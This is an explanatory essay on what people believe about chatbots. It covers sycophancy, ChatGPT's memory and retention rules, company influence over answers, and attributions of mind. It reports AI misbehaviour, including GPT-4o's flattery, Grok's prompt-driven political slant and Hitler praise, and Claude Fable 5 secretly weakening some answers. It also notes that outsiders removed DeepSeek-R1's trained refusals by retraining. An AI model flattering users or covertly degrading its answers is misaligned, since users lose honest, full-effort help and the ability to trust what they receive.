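The user's words are only one cause of a chatbot's answer. Another is how far the chatbot bends to them, and the developer has much more control over that. Profiles of the same 38 students made Gemini far more sycophantic but barely affected GPT-5.1. The Reddit user with the yes-man theory concluded, roughly, that a bad answer is the user's own fault because a chatbot only reflects its user. That conclusion doesn't follow even from the weak form of the mirroring claim.

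The April 2025 update to GPT-4o is an even clearer case. The model changed, since ChatGPT's roughly 500 million weekly users can't all have started seeking compliments on the same weekend. OpenAI accepted this, writing that user feedback is critical but that interpreting it correctly was the company's responsibility. This also answers the Reddit theory that everyone's taste for praise has shaped ChatGPT, because OpenAI decided how much weight to give users' ratings in training.

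Users also can't easily tell when a chatbot is adapting to them, since they don't see the answers other people get. Users are more responsible when they ask for flattery in their custom instructions, or reword a question until the chatbot approves of their plan. They are also responsible for what they leave out. Someone who describes a quarrel without mentioning the worst thing they said may get sympathy from a chatbot, but they would probably get it from an honest friend too.

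## Does it remember conversations and learn from them?

A product such as ChatGPT can hold the same fact in several places, each with its own rules, so beliefs about its memory that seem to conflict may be compatible. For example, some users who tell a chatbot about a new medical diagnosis might expect it to forget once the window closes. Others would assume that the diagnosis has been added to everything else the chatbot knows, that the chatbot is getting to know them as they talk, or that it has saved a note somewhere.

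For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China, aged 19 to 27, about ChatGPT's memory feature. Some thought ChatGPT remembers things only within one conversation, so they opened a new chat when it got stuck on a bad instruction. Others thought memory was further training, and one of them wondered whether the company relabels old chats and puts them back into the model. A third group thought memory was more selective, and one participant described the model extracting the important points and placing them in a separate "memory". Many said they didn't know how it worked, including an AI researcher who had never used the feature.

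The researchers call the single-conversation view a misconception, which seems harsh because participants had also used GPT-3.5 and several Chinese chatbots, and ChatGPT only got its memory feature in April 2024. Another participant said ChatGPT stacks the text of the conversation onto each new question. This is almost exactly how a context window works, but it doesn't explain how a fact gets from one chat into the next.

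The belief that chats become training data was also common in the 2023 interviews in which people drew what they thought happens to their messages, though Zhang and colleagues don't count how many people held each view.

### One diagnosis in five places

Suppose someone with a personal ChatGPT account and memory switched on types: "I've just found out I have coeliac disease. What can I eat for breakfast?" The table shows where the diagnosis may go.

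| Place | Who can reach it | How long it lasts | What deleting the chat does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | The model, on OpenAI's servers | While the chat is in use, and again if the user reopens it | Removes it |
| Product memory | ChatGPT, in later chats | Until the user deletes it or ChatGPT revises it | May leave a separately saved memory |
| OpenAI's stored copy of the chat | OpenAI, its service providers and, by order, a court | Until the user deletes the chat | Starts permanent deletion within 30 days, with exceptions |
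| Training data for a later model | OpenAI, and possibly users of the later model | As long as the data or the model exists | Doesn't change a model that OpenAI has already trained |
| Connected service | That service | As long as the service's own rules allow | Doesn't affect the service's copy |

The diagnosis stays in the context window while the chat continues, so if the user later asks about lunch, the model can leave out ordinary bread without a reminder. People reasonably call this learning, but if memory is off, a new chat starts without the diagnosis.

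Closing the window deletes nothing, however. The chat stays in the user's history, and OpenAI stays in possession of it.

### Notes for later chats

OpenAI has several times changed how ChatGPT carries facts between chats. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the original feature kept a list of saved memories, which ChatGPT wrote during a conversation, mostly in response to strong cues such as "remember". In April 2025 the company added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that draws on past chats without being asked. A stronger version followed in June 2026. It keeps a broad summary of the user and updates it over time, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" later becomes a note about a past trip. Under this system, the user may not find the coeliac diagnosis listed as a separate item.

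According to OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, memory can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. The page also states that memory doesn't retain every detail, and that the summary users can read may leave out some of what ChatGPT can draw on. The belief that ChatGPT remembers everything is therefore wrong, but users can't check exactly what it does remember.

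One of Zhang's participants complained that ChatGPT showed when it updated its memory but never showed which memories it had used in an answer. ChatGPT now sometimes lists sources below a personalised answer, although OpenAI warns that the list may be incomplete.

Removing a remembered fact, such as a diagnosis, takes more work than most people would guess. Telling ChatGPT "Don't mention this again" makes it bring up the diagnosis less often but leaves the original chat in place. A saved memory can remain after the user deletes the chat it came from, and deleting the memory doesn't delete the chat, so the user has to delete both. They also have to correct the summary and deal with any file or connected app that mentions the diagnosis. OpenAI may still keep a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days. Switching memory off doesn't delete past chats either, and if the user switches it back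 on, ChatGPT may create new memories from them.

OpenAI is more cautious with its healthcare customers. It leaves the newer memory system off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare and tells organisations not to enter patients' health information when they use it.

### What ChatGPT saved without a request

*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) examined what ChatGPT's saved memories contain. In February 2026, people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan donated their full ChatGPT histories. The researchers analysed 179,057 conversations from 1,057 users and the 7,051 memory entries that ChatGPT had saved for 766 of those users.

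Each entry came from a different conversation, so ChatGPT saved something from about 4 percent of conversations. Some of the conversations may be older than the memory feature, which would lower the figure. More importantly, the audit covers the saved list but not the background process, which can draw on far more.

To check whether users had asked for these memories, the researchers searched the message before each one for phrases such as "remember this" in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowing for misspellings. They found a request before 4.6 percent of the memories and classed the other 95.4 percent as automatic. The search could miss requests phrased differently, such as "from now on, call me Sam", so the true share of automatic memories is probably somewhat lower. Such requests would have to be very common to change the overall result.

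Zaman and Hoque argue that this contradicts OpenAI's documentation, which told users they could teach ChatGPT something new "by simply saying it". But that sentence doesn't rule out other ways of saving memories, and their paper's appendix reproduces a help page which said that ChatGPT may save details without being asked.

The conflict over health information is more serious. OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT* states that ChatGPT is trained not to remember sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user explicitly asks. Zaman and Hoque had a language model score every memory entry for health privacy risk, from 1 (no personal health data) to 5 (such as a patient number or a stigmatised condition). It gave 380 entries a score of 3 or more, which generally means at least an active symptom or a health hazard at home. Only about 327 of all 7,051 entries followed a recognised request.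 Even if all 327 were among the 380, about 53 of the 380 would have been saved without a recognised request. If requests were as rare for health as for everything else, the number would be about 360.

The researchers don't report how the two groups overlap, so the real number could be anywhere from 53 to 380. The researchers told the model to assume that any symptom was the user's own unless the user said otherwise, so some of these cases could be scoring errors, but hundreds of such errors are unlikely.

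The paper also reports that 41 percent of memory entries contained health disclosures, which is hard to reconcile with its own scores. The model gave 82 percent of entries the lowest score, meaning no personal health data, so by that measure at most 18 percent contained any. Most of the supposed disclosures were details such as age, gender and occupation, which the researchers meant to count only when they gave context to a medical question.

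A more useful figure is that 256 entries, or 3.6 percent, had one of the two highest scores. About the same share of the conversations scored that high, so the saved memories were not more sensitive than the conversations on average. A single note can still be more revealing than the chat it came from. In one example, whose details the researchers altered for privacy, a question about current symptoms became a note that the user has a persistent dry cough and a low evening fever. Another note combined a person's age, work and treatment for severe depression. OpenAI designed its newer system to revise memories as time passes, which might correct the note about the cough once it is out of date, but the researchers didn't test that system.

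Users may not notice when ChatGPT saves something. OpenAI says ChatGPT tells them, but when Zaman and Hoque tried the feature, the notice didn't always appear.

### Deleted chats and the 2025 court order

OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* explains that a chat stays in the user's account until the user deletes it. The deleted chat disappears from view immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. The company can keep it longer for security or legal reasons, or if it has already unlinked the chat from the account. Even a temporary chat, which never appears in the history, may stay on OpenAI's systems for 30 days.

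One of the people Zhang and colleagues interviewed was "skeptical whether it will be deleted from their database". For several months in 2025, this suspicion was correct for most ChatGPT users. The New York Times and other news organisations were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and on 13 May Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete. The court thought even short-lived data could be important evidence, according to *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*, a summary by the law firm Duane Morris.

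According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order applied to the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and to developers who had no agreement with OpenAI that it would store nothing, but not to Enterprise or Edu customers. OpenAI appealed, but Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they might be using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

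On 9 October the court approved the two sides' agreement to end the order. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the duty to preserve new data as of 26 September. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and continue preserving output from certain accounts.

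Someone in the US who deleted a chat in July 2025 would therefore have seen it disappear while OpenAI kept a copy. In October, OpenAI said it was still storing data from April to September and that only a small legal and security team could access it. It also said it would not give the data to the newspapers or the court "at this time". The ordinary 30-day rule again applies to chats deleted today.

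Courts can also order companies to hand over chats that nobody has deleted. In January 2026, Stein upheld orders for OpenAI to hand over 20 million chat logs and rejected its objection that this would invade users' privacy, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. In July 2026, the news organisations asked for sanctions against OpenAI, accusing it of deleting conversation logs, as Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports.

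### Can a chat end up in the next model?

OpenAI may train on personal chats unless the user opts out. According to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*, the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans. Users can switch it off in the data controls, but this only keeps new conversations out of training. The same setting covers what ChatGPT has remembered about the user. OpenAI doesn't train on business and education accounts by default.

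Even if a user has opted out, OpenAI may train on a whole conversation if the user rates an answer in it with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. A thumbs-up for the breakfast advice could therefore make the diagnosis available for training. OpenAI's *Temporary chat FAQ* says that temporary chats are exempt from training unless the user saves them.

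These terms allow OpenAI to train on a chat, but they don't mean that it trains on every one. Any training happens later and produces a new set of weights, so the model doesn't learn the diagnosis while the user is typing. If a colleague asks ChatGPT about the user the next day from a separate account, the answer won't draw on the chat about coeliac disease.

Even a model trained on the chat might not be able to repeat the diagnosis, because models are unreliable on facts that appear only once in their training text. But they do memorise some passages, so there is still some risk. If a model retains the diagnosis, OpenAI can't delete it as it would delete a saved memory, because the weights contain no separate entry for it.

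### Connected services

Chatbots can pass information to other companies' services, and people have quite different pictures of this. When Wang and colleagues asked 21 people in the US to draw where their data went during a hotel booking, the drawings for Gemini showed four different roles for the chatbot:

| Role of the chatbot | What happens to the data | Gemini | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key player | The chatbot handles the booking itself and exchanges data with its parent company | 4 people | 0 |
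| Medium | The chatbot passes the data to its parent company, which arranges the booking | 4 | 0 |
| Representation | The chatbot and its parent company are the same thing | 4 | 0 |
| Agent | The chatbot sends the data straight to the booking service | 9 | 21 |

Twenty of the 21 participants had privacy concerns about Gemini, but only five had them about ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues think that the Expedia logo in ChatGPT made the flow of data easier to understand, whereas Google's hotel service blended into Google. The booking process may have mattered as much, because Gemini appeared to complete the booking, while ChatGPT gave people a link to finish it on Expedia. Six participants thought ChatGPT didn't need a privacy notice because it hadn't asked them for anything sensitive.

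The agent picture leaves out the chatbot's parent company. OpenAI receives anything a user types into ChatGPT, whether or not the data then goes to Expedia. One participant correctly said, "if you're sharing with Gemini, you're sharing with Google."

If the user with coeliac disease asks ChatGPT to find a hotel that serves gluten-free breakfasts, the booking service may receive the dietary requirement too. ChatGPT can also send it from memory when the user doesn't mention it. OpenAI says ChatGPT may use remembered details, such as dietary preferences, to write better web searches, so a request for a restaurant could become a search for gluten-free restaurants.

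ChatGPT can also get information from connected services. If it reads a clinic's email in the user's Gmail, disconnecting Gmail prevents further access, but OpenAI's *How to delete and archive chats in ChatGPT* warns that information already used stays in the chat until the user deletes that chat.

Some of the people Wang and colleagues interviewed expected chatbot companies to sell their data to marketers. OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ* says the company shares chat content with service providers under confidentiality rules, but not for marketing or advertising. This promise about sharing doesn't cover how OpenAI itself chooses which ads to show.

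### Which belief fits which product?

Claude and Gemini also have memory features, and *What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compares their controls with ChatGPT's. In all three products, users can switch off memory or references to past chats, view what the product has kept, and delete parts of it. They can also start a chat that won't add to memory, called a temporary chat in ChatGPT and Gemini and an incognito chat in Claude. They have to choose this mode at the start, so it doesn't help someone who mentions a diagnosis partway through an ordinary chat and then regrets it.

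Zaman and Hoque say Claude's memory is mainly material that users manage themselves, such as project files and instructions. But their source is a paper about Claude Code, the programming tool, and an incognito mode would have little purpose if ordinary chats never contributed to Claude's memory. They say Gemini's memory is closely tied to Google's other services, so Gemini might combine a health question with the user's email or calendar.

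The belief that a chatbot forgets when the window closes fits the language model in all three products, because its weights don't change during a chat. It also fits what users experience when memory is off. It doesn't fit ChatGPT with memory on, and OpenAI's servers keep even a temporary chat after the window closes.

"It keeps notes" was a good description of ChatGPT's original saved memories. The newer system is closer to "it learns about me", because it builds a profile of the user from many conversations. That profile is stored as text, and the model itself doesn't change.

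No chatbot product adds every chat to its knowledge as people talk, though some people believe this happens. A personal ChatGPT account on default settings comes closest, because OpenAI may use its chats to train a later model. Anthropic and Google set their own terms for storage and training, so Claude and Gemini users can't rely on OpenAI's 30-day deletion rule or its opt-out.

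## Does the company decide what it says?

Companies have a lot of control over how their chatbots tend to behave, but much less over any particular answer. People who believe the company tells a chatbot what to say can mean different things by it. Many respondents in the Searchlight survey thought chatbots use prewritten responses or follow writing rules set by programmers. Other people suspect that companies make chatbots follow a political line, or think safety training puts a filter over a neutral model. Some paying customers believe companies secretly weaken their models to save money.

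Companies can influence answers in several ways, some much more exact than others:

| What the company controls | How it affects answers | How precise it is |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Determines which facts and opinions the model meets, and how often | Low: nobody can work out a particular answer from the data |
| Example answers | The model learns to imitate their manner and content | Fair for similar questions, uncertain for others |
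| Written rules of behaviour | Guide the people and models that write examples and score answers | Depends on how well training and testing reflect them |
| Reward model | Training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common | Fair, with side effects such as ChatGPT's goblins |
| System prompt | The model reads it before the user's message | Quick to change, but the model may overdo an instruction or neglect it |
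| Filters | Block or replace a message | Exact about what the user sees, but they can catch the wrong messages |

### Scripts and rules

Some older chatbots did work from scripts. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, matched keywords in the user's message to prepared sentence patterns, and some customer-service bots still offer fixed replies. In a current chatbot, the closest thing to a script is a filter that replaces an answer with a standard message. The model learns from example answers that people wrote, but it doesn't store them as replies to send later, and it can answer questions nobody at the company thought of.

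Companies do write rules, usually in ordinary language. But the effects of a rule in a system prompt are harder to predict than those of a rule in conventional software. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an example from April 2026. In the system prompt for Claude Code, its programming tool, the company instructed the model to write no more than 25 words between actions and 100 words in its final reply, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. After users complained about the quality of Claude's work, Anthropic removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. On one test, the instruction about length had lowered the scores of two models by 3 percent. The company deleted it four days after release.

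### Grok and the political line

The best evidence that a company can give its chatbot a political slant comes from Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI runs on his social network, X. In February 2025, users who asked Grok to show its reasoning found an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Czopek reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025) that an xAI engineer confirmed the change. He said an employee had made the change without Musk's involvement, and that xAI had reversed it once users pointed it out.

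In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball, animals and taxes. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt that told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), the company said the change had bypassed its normal review. So someone was able to give Grok a political instruction, though we have only xAI's word that nobody had approved it.

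Whoever wrote the instruction changed the subject of Grok's replies but didn't get a clear endorsement of the genocide claim. When a user asked about a baseball pitcher's pay, Grok's reply didn't mention baseball. It called the genocide claim "highly debated" and added that South African courts had described it as "imagined".

Musk has openly promised to change answers he disliked. WBUR (2025) reports that when Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization, he said he would "fix that by morning", and that the new answer was low fertility rates, a favourite concern of his. One changed answer could be chance, so The New York Times tested Grok on 41 political questions from a survey organisation, using system prompts that xAI had published at different times. Grok declined to say which political side had been more violent since 2016 when given the May prompt, but named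 the left when given the July prompt, which encouraged "politically incorrect" claims.

FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) reports that by 11 July, Grok's answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, particularly on government and the economy, while about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that a version of Grok for businesses, which ran without the instructions in the public version's system prompt, gave much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This makes the system prompt a more likely source of the public version's slant than the training.

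### The July 2025 episode

On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler in posts and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI said that an update late on 7 July had accidentally restored old instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The instruction about politically incorrect claims had looked like the obvious cause, because xAI had added it to Grok's published prompt over the holiday weekend before the posts. Musk said that Grok had been too eager to please its users.

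These explanations are compatible, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. xAI had promised in May to publish its system prompts so people could inspect them. But Willison found that the published history was missing one sentence that xAI blamed for the July posts, about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct.

Musk also wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*. He would not have needed to wait for a new model if he could have dictated Grok's politics line by line.

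The next version, Grok 4, sometimes followed Musk's opinions, though xAI said nobody had told it to. According to xAI's explanation, reproduced in Willison (2025), when a user asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinions, but that it was made by xAI, and then searched for what the company or Musk had said. The news agency AFP, in a report on SpaceDaily, described the same behaviour. When asked whether humans should colonise Mars, Grok 4 first looked up Musk's latest posts on the subject and then gave his opinion as its main answer. A user who saw this would reasonably conclude that xAI had programmed Grok to agree with Musk. xAI said it changed the prompt to stop this.

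### Slant without an instruction

Most chatbot owners don't announce political corrections in public, but people still find their chatbots slanted. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, 2025), more than 10,000 Americans judged answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Respondents, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as leaning left. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, people rated the answers as more neutral. These judgements depend on where each reader places the political middle, but agreement between the parties makes them harder to dismiss.

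A slant in a chatbot's answers doesn't show that anyone intended it. It can come from the text the model learned from, the people who rated its answers, or a company's rules about respectful language. Researchers have looked for such slants in reward models.

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models on 493 questions from Pew opinion surveys. Each model scored every available answer, and a formula turned the scores into shares, as if the model were a whole population filling in the survey:

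share of an answer = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all the answers

Elle then compared these shares with the real answers of 60 groups of Americans. The reward models came closest to people from the South and people with less formal education. They were further from some religious groups and from people at the political extremes. All seven models ranked the groups in a broadly similar order, with an average correlation of 0.67.

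People who think models share Silicon Valley's politics wouldn't expect this pattern. But with this method, a reward model that scores all the answers about equally will look most like whichever group is most divided, even if it doesn't share that group's opinions.

*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) instead compared scores for left-leaning and right-leaning statements, and found that open reward models tended to score the left-leaning ones higher. Models that the researchers trained only to score true statements above false ones also leaned left. The two studies measure different things, so both results can be right. Neither used the reward models behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which the companies keep private.

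A company can measure a slant it didn't plan and decide whether to correct it. Companies can also decide when a chatbot should give an opinion, which may be why the models in Timoneda's experiment differed so much on abortion.

### Is safety training a removable filter?

Some safety measures are filters. When someone asks Claude Fable 5 for certain kinds of help with cybersecurity or biology, the product passes the request to a less powerful model and tells the user it has done so. Anthropic could remove or adjust a check like this without retraining the model.

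Safety training is different because it changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. Lin adds that there is no neutral earlier version of the model to recover. Even before safety training, a pretrained model reflects the norms and omissions of its training text.

DeepSeek controls what DeepSeek-R1 says through both filters in its official app and the model's training. People who download the model and run it on their own computers avoid the filters, but the training still makes it refuse some political questions or answer them with the Chinese government's position. The training can also make the model stop reasoning step by step when it reaches a politically sensitive question in a request that also contains harmless ones.

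Some of the independent groups that removed much of this behaviour trained R1 further on factual answers to the questions it used to refuse. Others found and edited the weights most closely associated with censorship.

Their success supports the filter theory more than Lin's summary of it suggests. If people can remove the refusals and keep most of the ability, the refusals and the ability are, for practical purposes, at least partly separable. But the groups that retrained R1 had to choose which answers counted as factual and uncensored, so they replaced DeepSeek's choices with their own. The retrained models' answers may well be more accurate, but they didn't come from a neutral model that already existed beneath the refusals.

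### Do companies secretly weaken their models?

People have complained that chatbots are getting worse almost since ChatGPT was released. In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou appeared to confirm these complaints in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* When they asked GPT-4 whether various numbers were prime, the March version was right 97.6 percent of the time and the June version only 2.4 percent.

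The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered that a number was prime, and the June version nearly always answered that it wasn't, but neither really checked. The test showed that the model's habit had changed, but not that it had lost an ability. The study also found that less of GPT-4's code ran as written in June, mainly because the model had started to put formatting marks around it. A change like that can break a customer's software even if the model is no less capable.

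Users of Claude complained about worse answers in August 2025, and this time there was a real fault. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the decline to three bugs. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8 percent of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, but 16 percent in the worst hour, after a routine change to how the company distributed requests among its servers. About 30 percent of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong servers. The software tended to keep sending a user's later messages to the same servers, so some people repeatedly got worse answers while others noticed nothing.

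The other two bugs disrupted the choice of tokens. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of English answers. The other could make the software discard the most probable token. Anthropic's tests missed the bugs, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, and the company's privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read.

Anthropic stated that it never reduces quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load". But its account doesn't fully rule out the users' suspicion about money, because the bug that discarded tokens came from a shortcut the company used because it ran faster. If the account is accurate, Anthropic didn't choose to give people worse answers, but its effort to save computing time contributed to them.

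### Two cases from 2026

In spring 2026, Claude Code users again reported worse results. According to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), many believed that Anthropic had "nerfed" the model to control costs or to free computing power for Mythos, a larger model it had not yet released. Anthropic denied both motives. It later identified three causes: the line about length in the system prompt, a bug, and a deliberate reduction in how much the model reasoned by default.

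The bug appeared on 26 March in a change meant to make old sessions cheaper and faster to resume. The software should have deleted Claude's earlier reasoning once, after an hour without activity, but it kept doing so at every turn. Claude therefore kept working without a record of why it had started. Users saw it forget things and repeat itself, as a weaker model might have done.

The reduction in reasoning is closer to what users suspected. On 4 March, Anthropic changed the default effort setting from high to medium, although its own tests had shown that medium effort gave slightly less capable answers. The company said that high effort sometimes made the program appear frozen and used up customers' allowances. It announced the change in a message inside Claude Code, where users could switch back. But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reports that people on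 the Pro plan couldn't change the setting in the desktop app. Anthropic restored the higher setting on 7 April.

Anthropic did knowingly give people somewhat less capable answers by default, but it wasn't secret, and the motive is harder to establish. Subscribers pay a fixed fee, so when the model reasons less, Anthropic saves computing power and customers use less of their allowance. Nolan notes that the company was having outages and had tightened its usage limits at busy times. This makes it plausible that Anthropic was trying to cut costs, but doesn't prove it.

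An outsider's analysis shows how hard it is to find the cause from usage records. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, apparently wrote it. She found that between late February and early March, Claude began reading less of the surrounding code before editing files, and she linked this to shallower reasoning. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that she had probably misread some of the data because Anthropic had stopped displaying the full reasoning. The bug can't explain her findings, since it appeared about three weeks later, but the lower effort setting might explain some of them. When Anthropic's account came out, Fortune (2026) quoted one user who appreciated the explanation but still didn't fully trust it.

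In that account, Anthropic wrote, "We never intentionally degrade our models." Less than seven weeks later, it released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that could deliberately weaken answers without telling the user. The safeguard applied to requests for help with advanced AI development, such as building systems to train large models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company expected it to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

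Anthropic gave safety, not cost, as its reason for weakening some answers. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company as saying it was worried about helping other developers build similarly risky systems without similar safeguards. Critics thought it was protecting its lead. Anthropic had disclosed the policy in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, but people who received a weakened answer had no way to know it had been weakened. After a day of protest, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the restriction visible.

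### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can check open models such as DeepSeek-R1 most thoroughly. With closed models, researchers can send the same questions through the developer interface under different system prompts, as the New York Times did with Grok. But this method leaves out whatever the company adds in its own apps. The Claude Code problems of spring 2026 didn't affect Anthropic's developer interface, so a test there would have missed them.

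Small changes are also hard to detect. If a model's success rate on programming tasks fell from 80 to 77 percent, a tester would need about 2,900 attempts with each version to have an 80 percent chance of noticing, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm. Someone who has had a frustrating week with a chatbot may have found a real fault, but they may also have had harder tasks or bad luck. Reports with specific examples are still useful, and Anthropic credits such examples with helping it find the bugs in both years.

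Even a good test shows only that answers have changed, not why the company changed them. Reporters learned why OpenAI had released the flattering version of GPT-4o by interviewing its employees. The hidden limits on Fable 5 became known because Anthropic had described them in its system card. They affected three requests in every 10,000, so users would have had little chance of discovering them on their own.

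## Does it mean what it says, and can it explain itself?

People often explain a chatbot's behaviour as they would another person's, by attributing beliefs, wishes or feelings of its own to it. They say that it lied, that it wants to please them or that it cares about them. For example, Anthropic decided that Claude Fable 5 should weaken some answers without telling the user, but anyone who noticed might well have said that Claude was hiding something.

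### How many people see a mind in a chatbot?

In an early survey, conducted in 2023 and published in 2024, the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 US adults to rate ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience on a scale from 1 (clearly none) to 100. Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* reports that 67 percent saw at least some possibility that ChatGPT has such experience. In a statement from the University of Waterloo, Colombatto said that for most of the public, AI consciousness "is already a reality".

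That goes too far, because anyone who chose a number above 1 counted towards the 67 percent. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, put the same question to 410 US adults in the summer of 2024. 57 percent chose a number above 1, but the median was only 6. It's also unclear what a 6 means, because one person may be thinking of a very faint consciousness and another of a small chance that ChatGPT is conscious at all. *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?*, a survey of 1,736 people in Poland, used the same scale and found that 74 percent attributed at least minimal consciousness to ChatGPT.

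A more direct question produces a much lower figure. In Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026), 17 percent of 1,344 US adults surveyed in November 2026 thought that some current AIs are sentient. The figure was 18 percent in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and about one in five in the 2023 survey described by Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024), in *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*

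In the 2023 study, people who used ChatGPT more often rated it as more conscious, and Colombatto concluded that conversation alone can lead us to see a mind. But people who already see a mind in ChatGPT may use it more because they enjoy talking to it more. The trend over time also fits her explanation poorly. Sentience Institute found that more people saw AI as having emotions in 2023 than in 2021, but by 2026 the figure had fallen back to its 2021 level, even though far more people were using chatbots.

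Most people also distinguish between intelligence and feeling. The 410 people surveyed by Colombatto and colleagues gave ChatGPT an average of 59 out of 100 for abilities such as planning and reasoning, but only 12 for states such as fear and happiness. Signs of self-reflection and emotion in a chatbot's replies may do more than apparent knowledge to make it seem conscious. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes an earlier survey that found this, though the same sign made some people more inclined to see consciousness and others less.

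The way people talk about chatbots is a poor guide to what they believe about them. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a review which found that people regularly attribute beliefs and intentions to systems they admit have none. Someone who complains that ChatGPT "thinks I live in Leeds" may not believe that it thinks, just as someone who says their car "doesn't want to start" doesn't believe that the car has desires.

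### "It lied to me"

Zhan, Xu and colleagues, in *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025), surveyed 220 ChatGPT users in the UK and US about answers they considered deceptive. The most common complaints were oversimplified answers (54 percent) and outdated information (47 percent), and 16 percent reported made-up stories. Few people would call an oversimplified answer a lie. The researchers supplied the categories and recruited only people who said they had received deceptive answers, so the survey can't show how many users think ChatGPT lies.

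Their early 2024 interviews with 12 of these users are more informative. Nine said that ChatGPT doesn't deceive on purpose. One of them said, "It hasn't lied to me," and blamed the false answers on incompetence. Only six offered any explanation for such answers, and three of those thought ChatGPT tries to produce something that sounds coherent whatever the question. That is close to the truth about why models guess, although it attributes an intention to the model.

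Inexperienced users may be quicker to see intent in a chatbot's behavior. In *How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?* (Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro, 2025), 20 people used ChatGPT 3.5 and saw it produce meaningless replies. Those with a background in computer science or plenty of practice with language models treated the replies as errors, but novices thought the model had produced them of its own accord. A chatbot that had seemed polite and soothing could suddenly seem alien, or like a human-like being that might be hostile.

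The study is small and the model is old, but chatbots still produce strange output. In 2025, a bug put Thai and Chinese characters into Claude's English answers, and users could easily have taken them as a sign of some kind of inner life.

An apology can also make a chatbot seem to have a mind. In *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed 10,536 messages from 36 US undergraduates. Apologies from ChatGPT were the strongest predictor they measured of a student using it more the following week. The researchers suggest that people apply social rules to computers without deciding to, so when ChatGPT admits a mistake, it feels as if a relationship has been repaired. But ChatGPT usually apologises after someone has objected to an answer, and students who object may be the ones who would have come back anyway. It is also unclear from the logs whether any of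 them thought ChatGPT was sorry.

Rainie and Anderson (2026) report in *Human Purpose in Peril* that 22 percent of the US chatbot users they surveyed in May 2026 said they had felt manipulated. These users could have meant manipulation by the company as easily as by the chatbot.

### Machine, tool or companion

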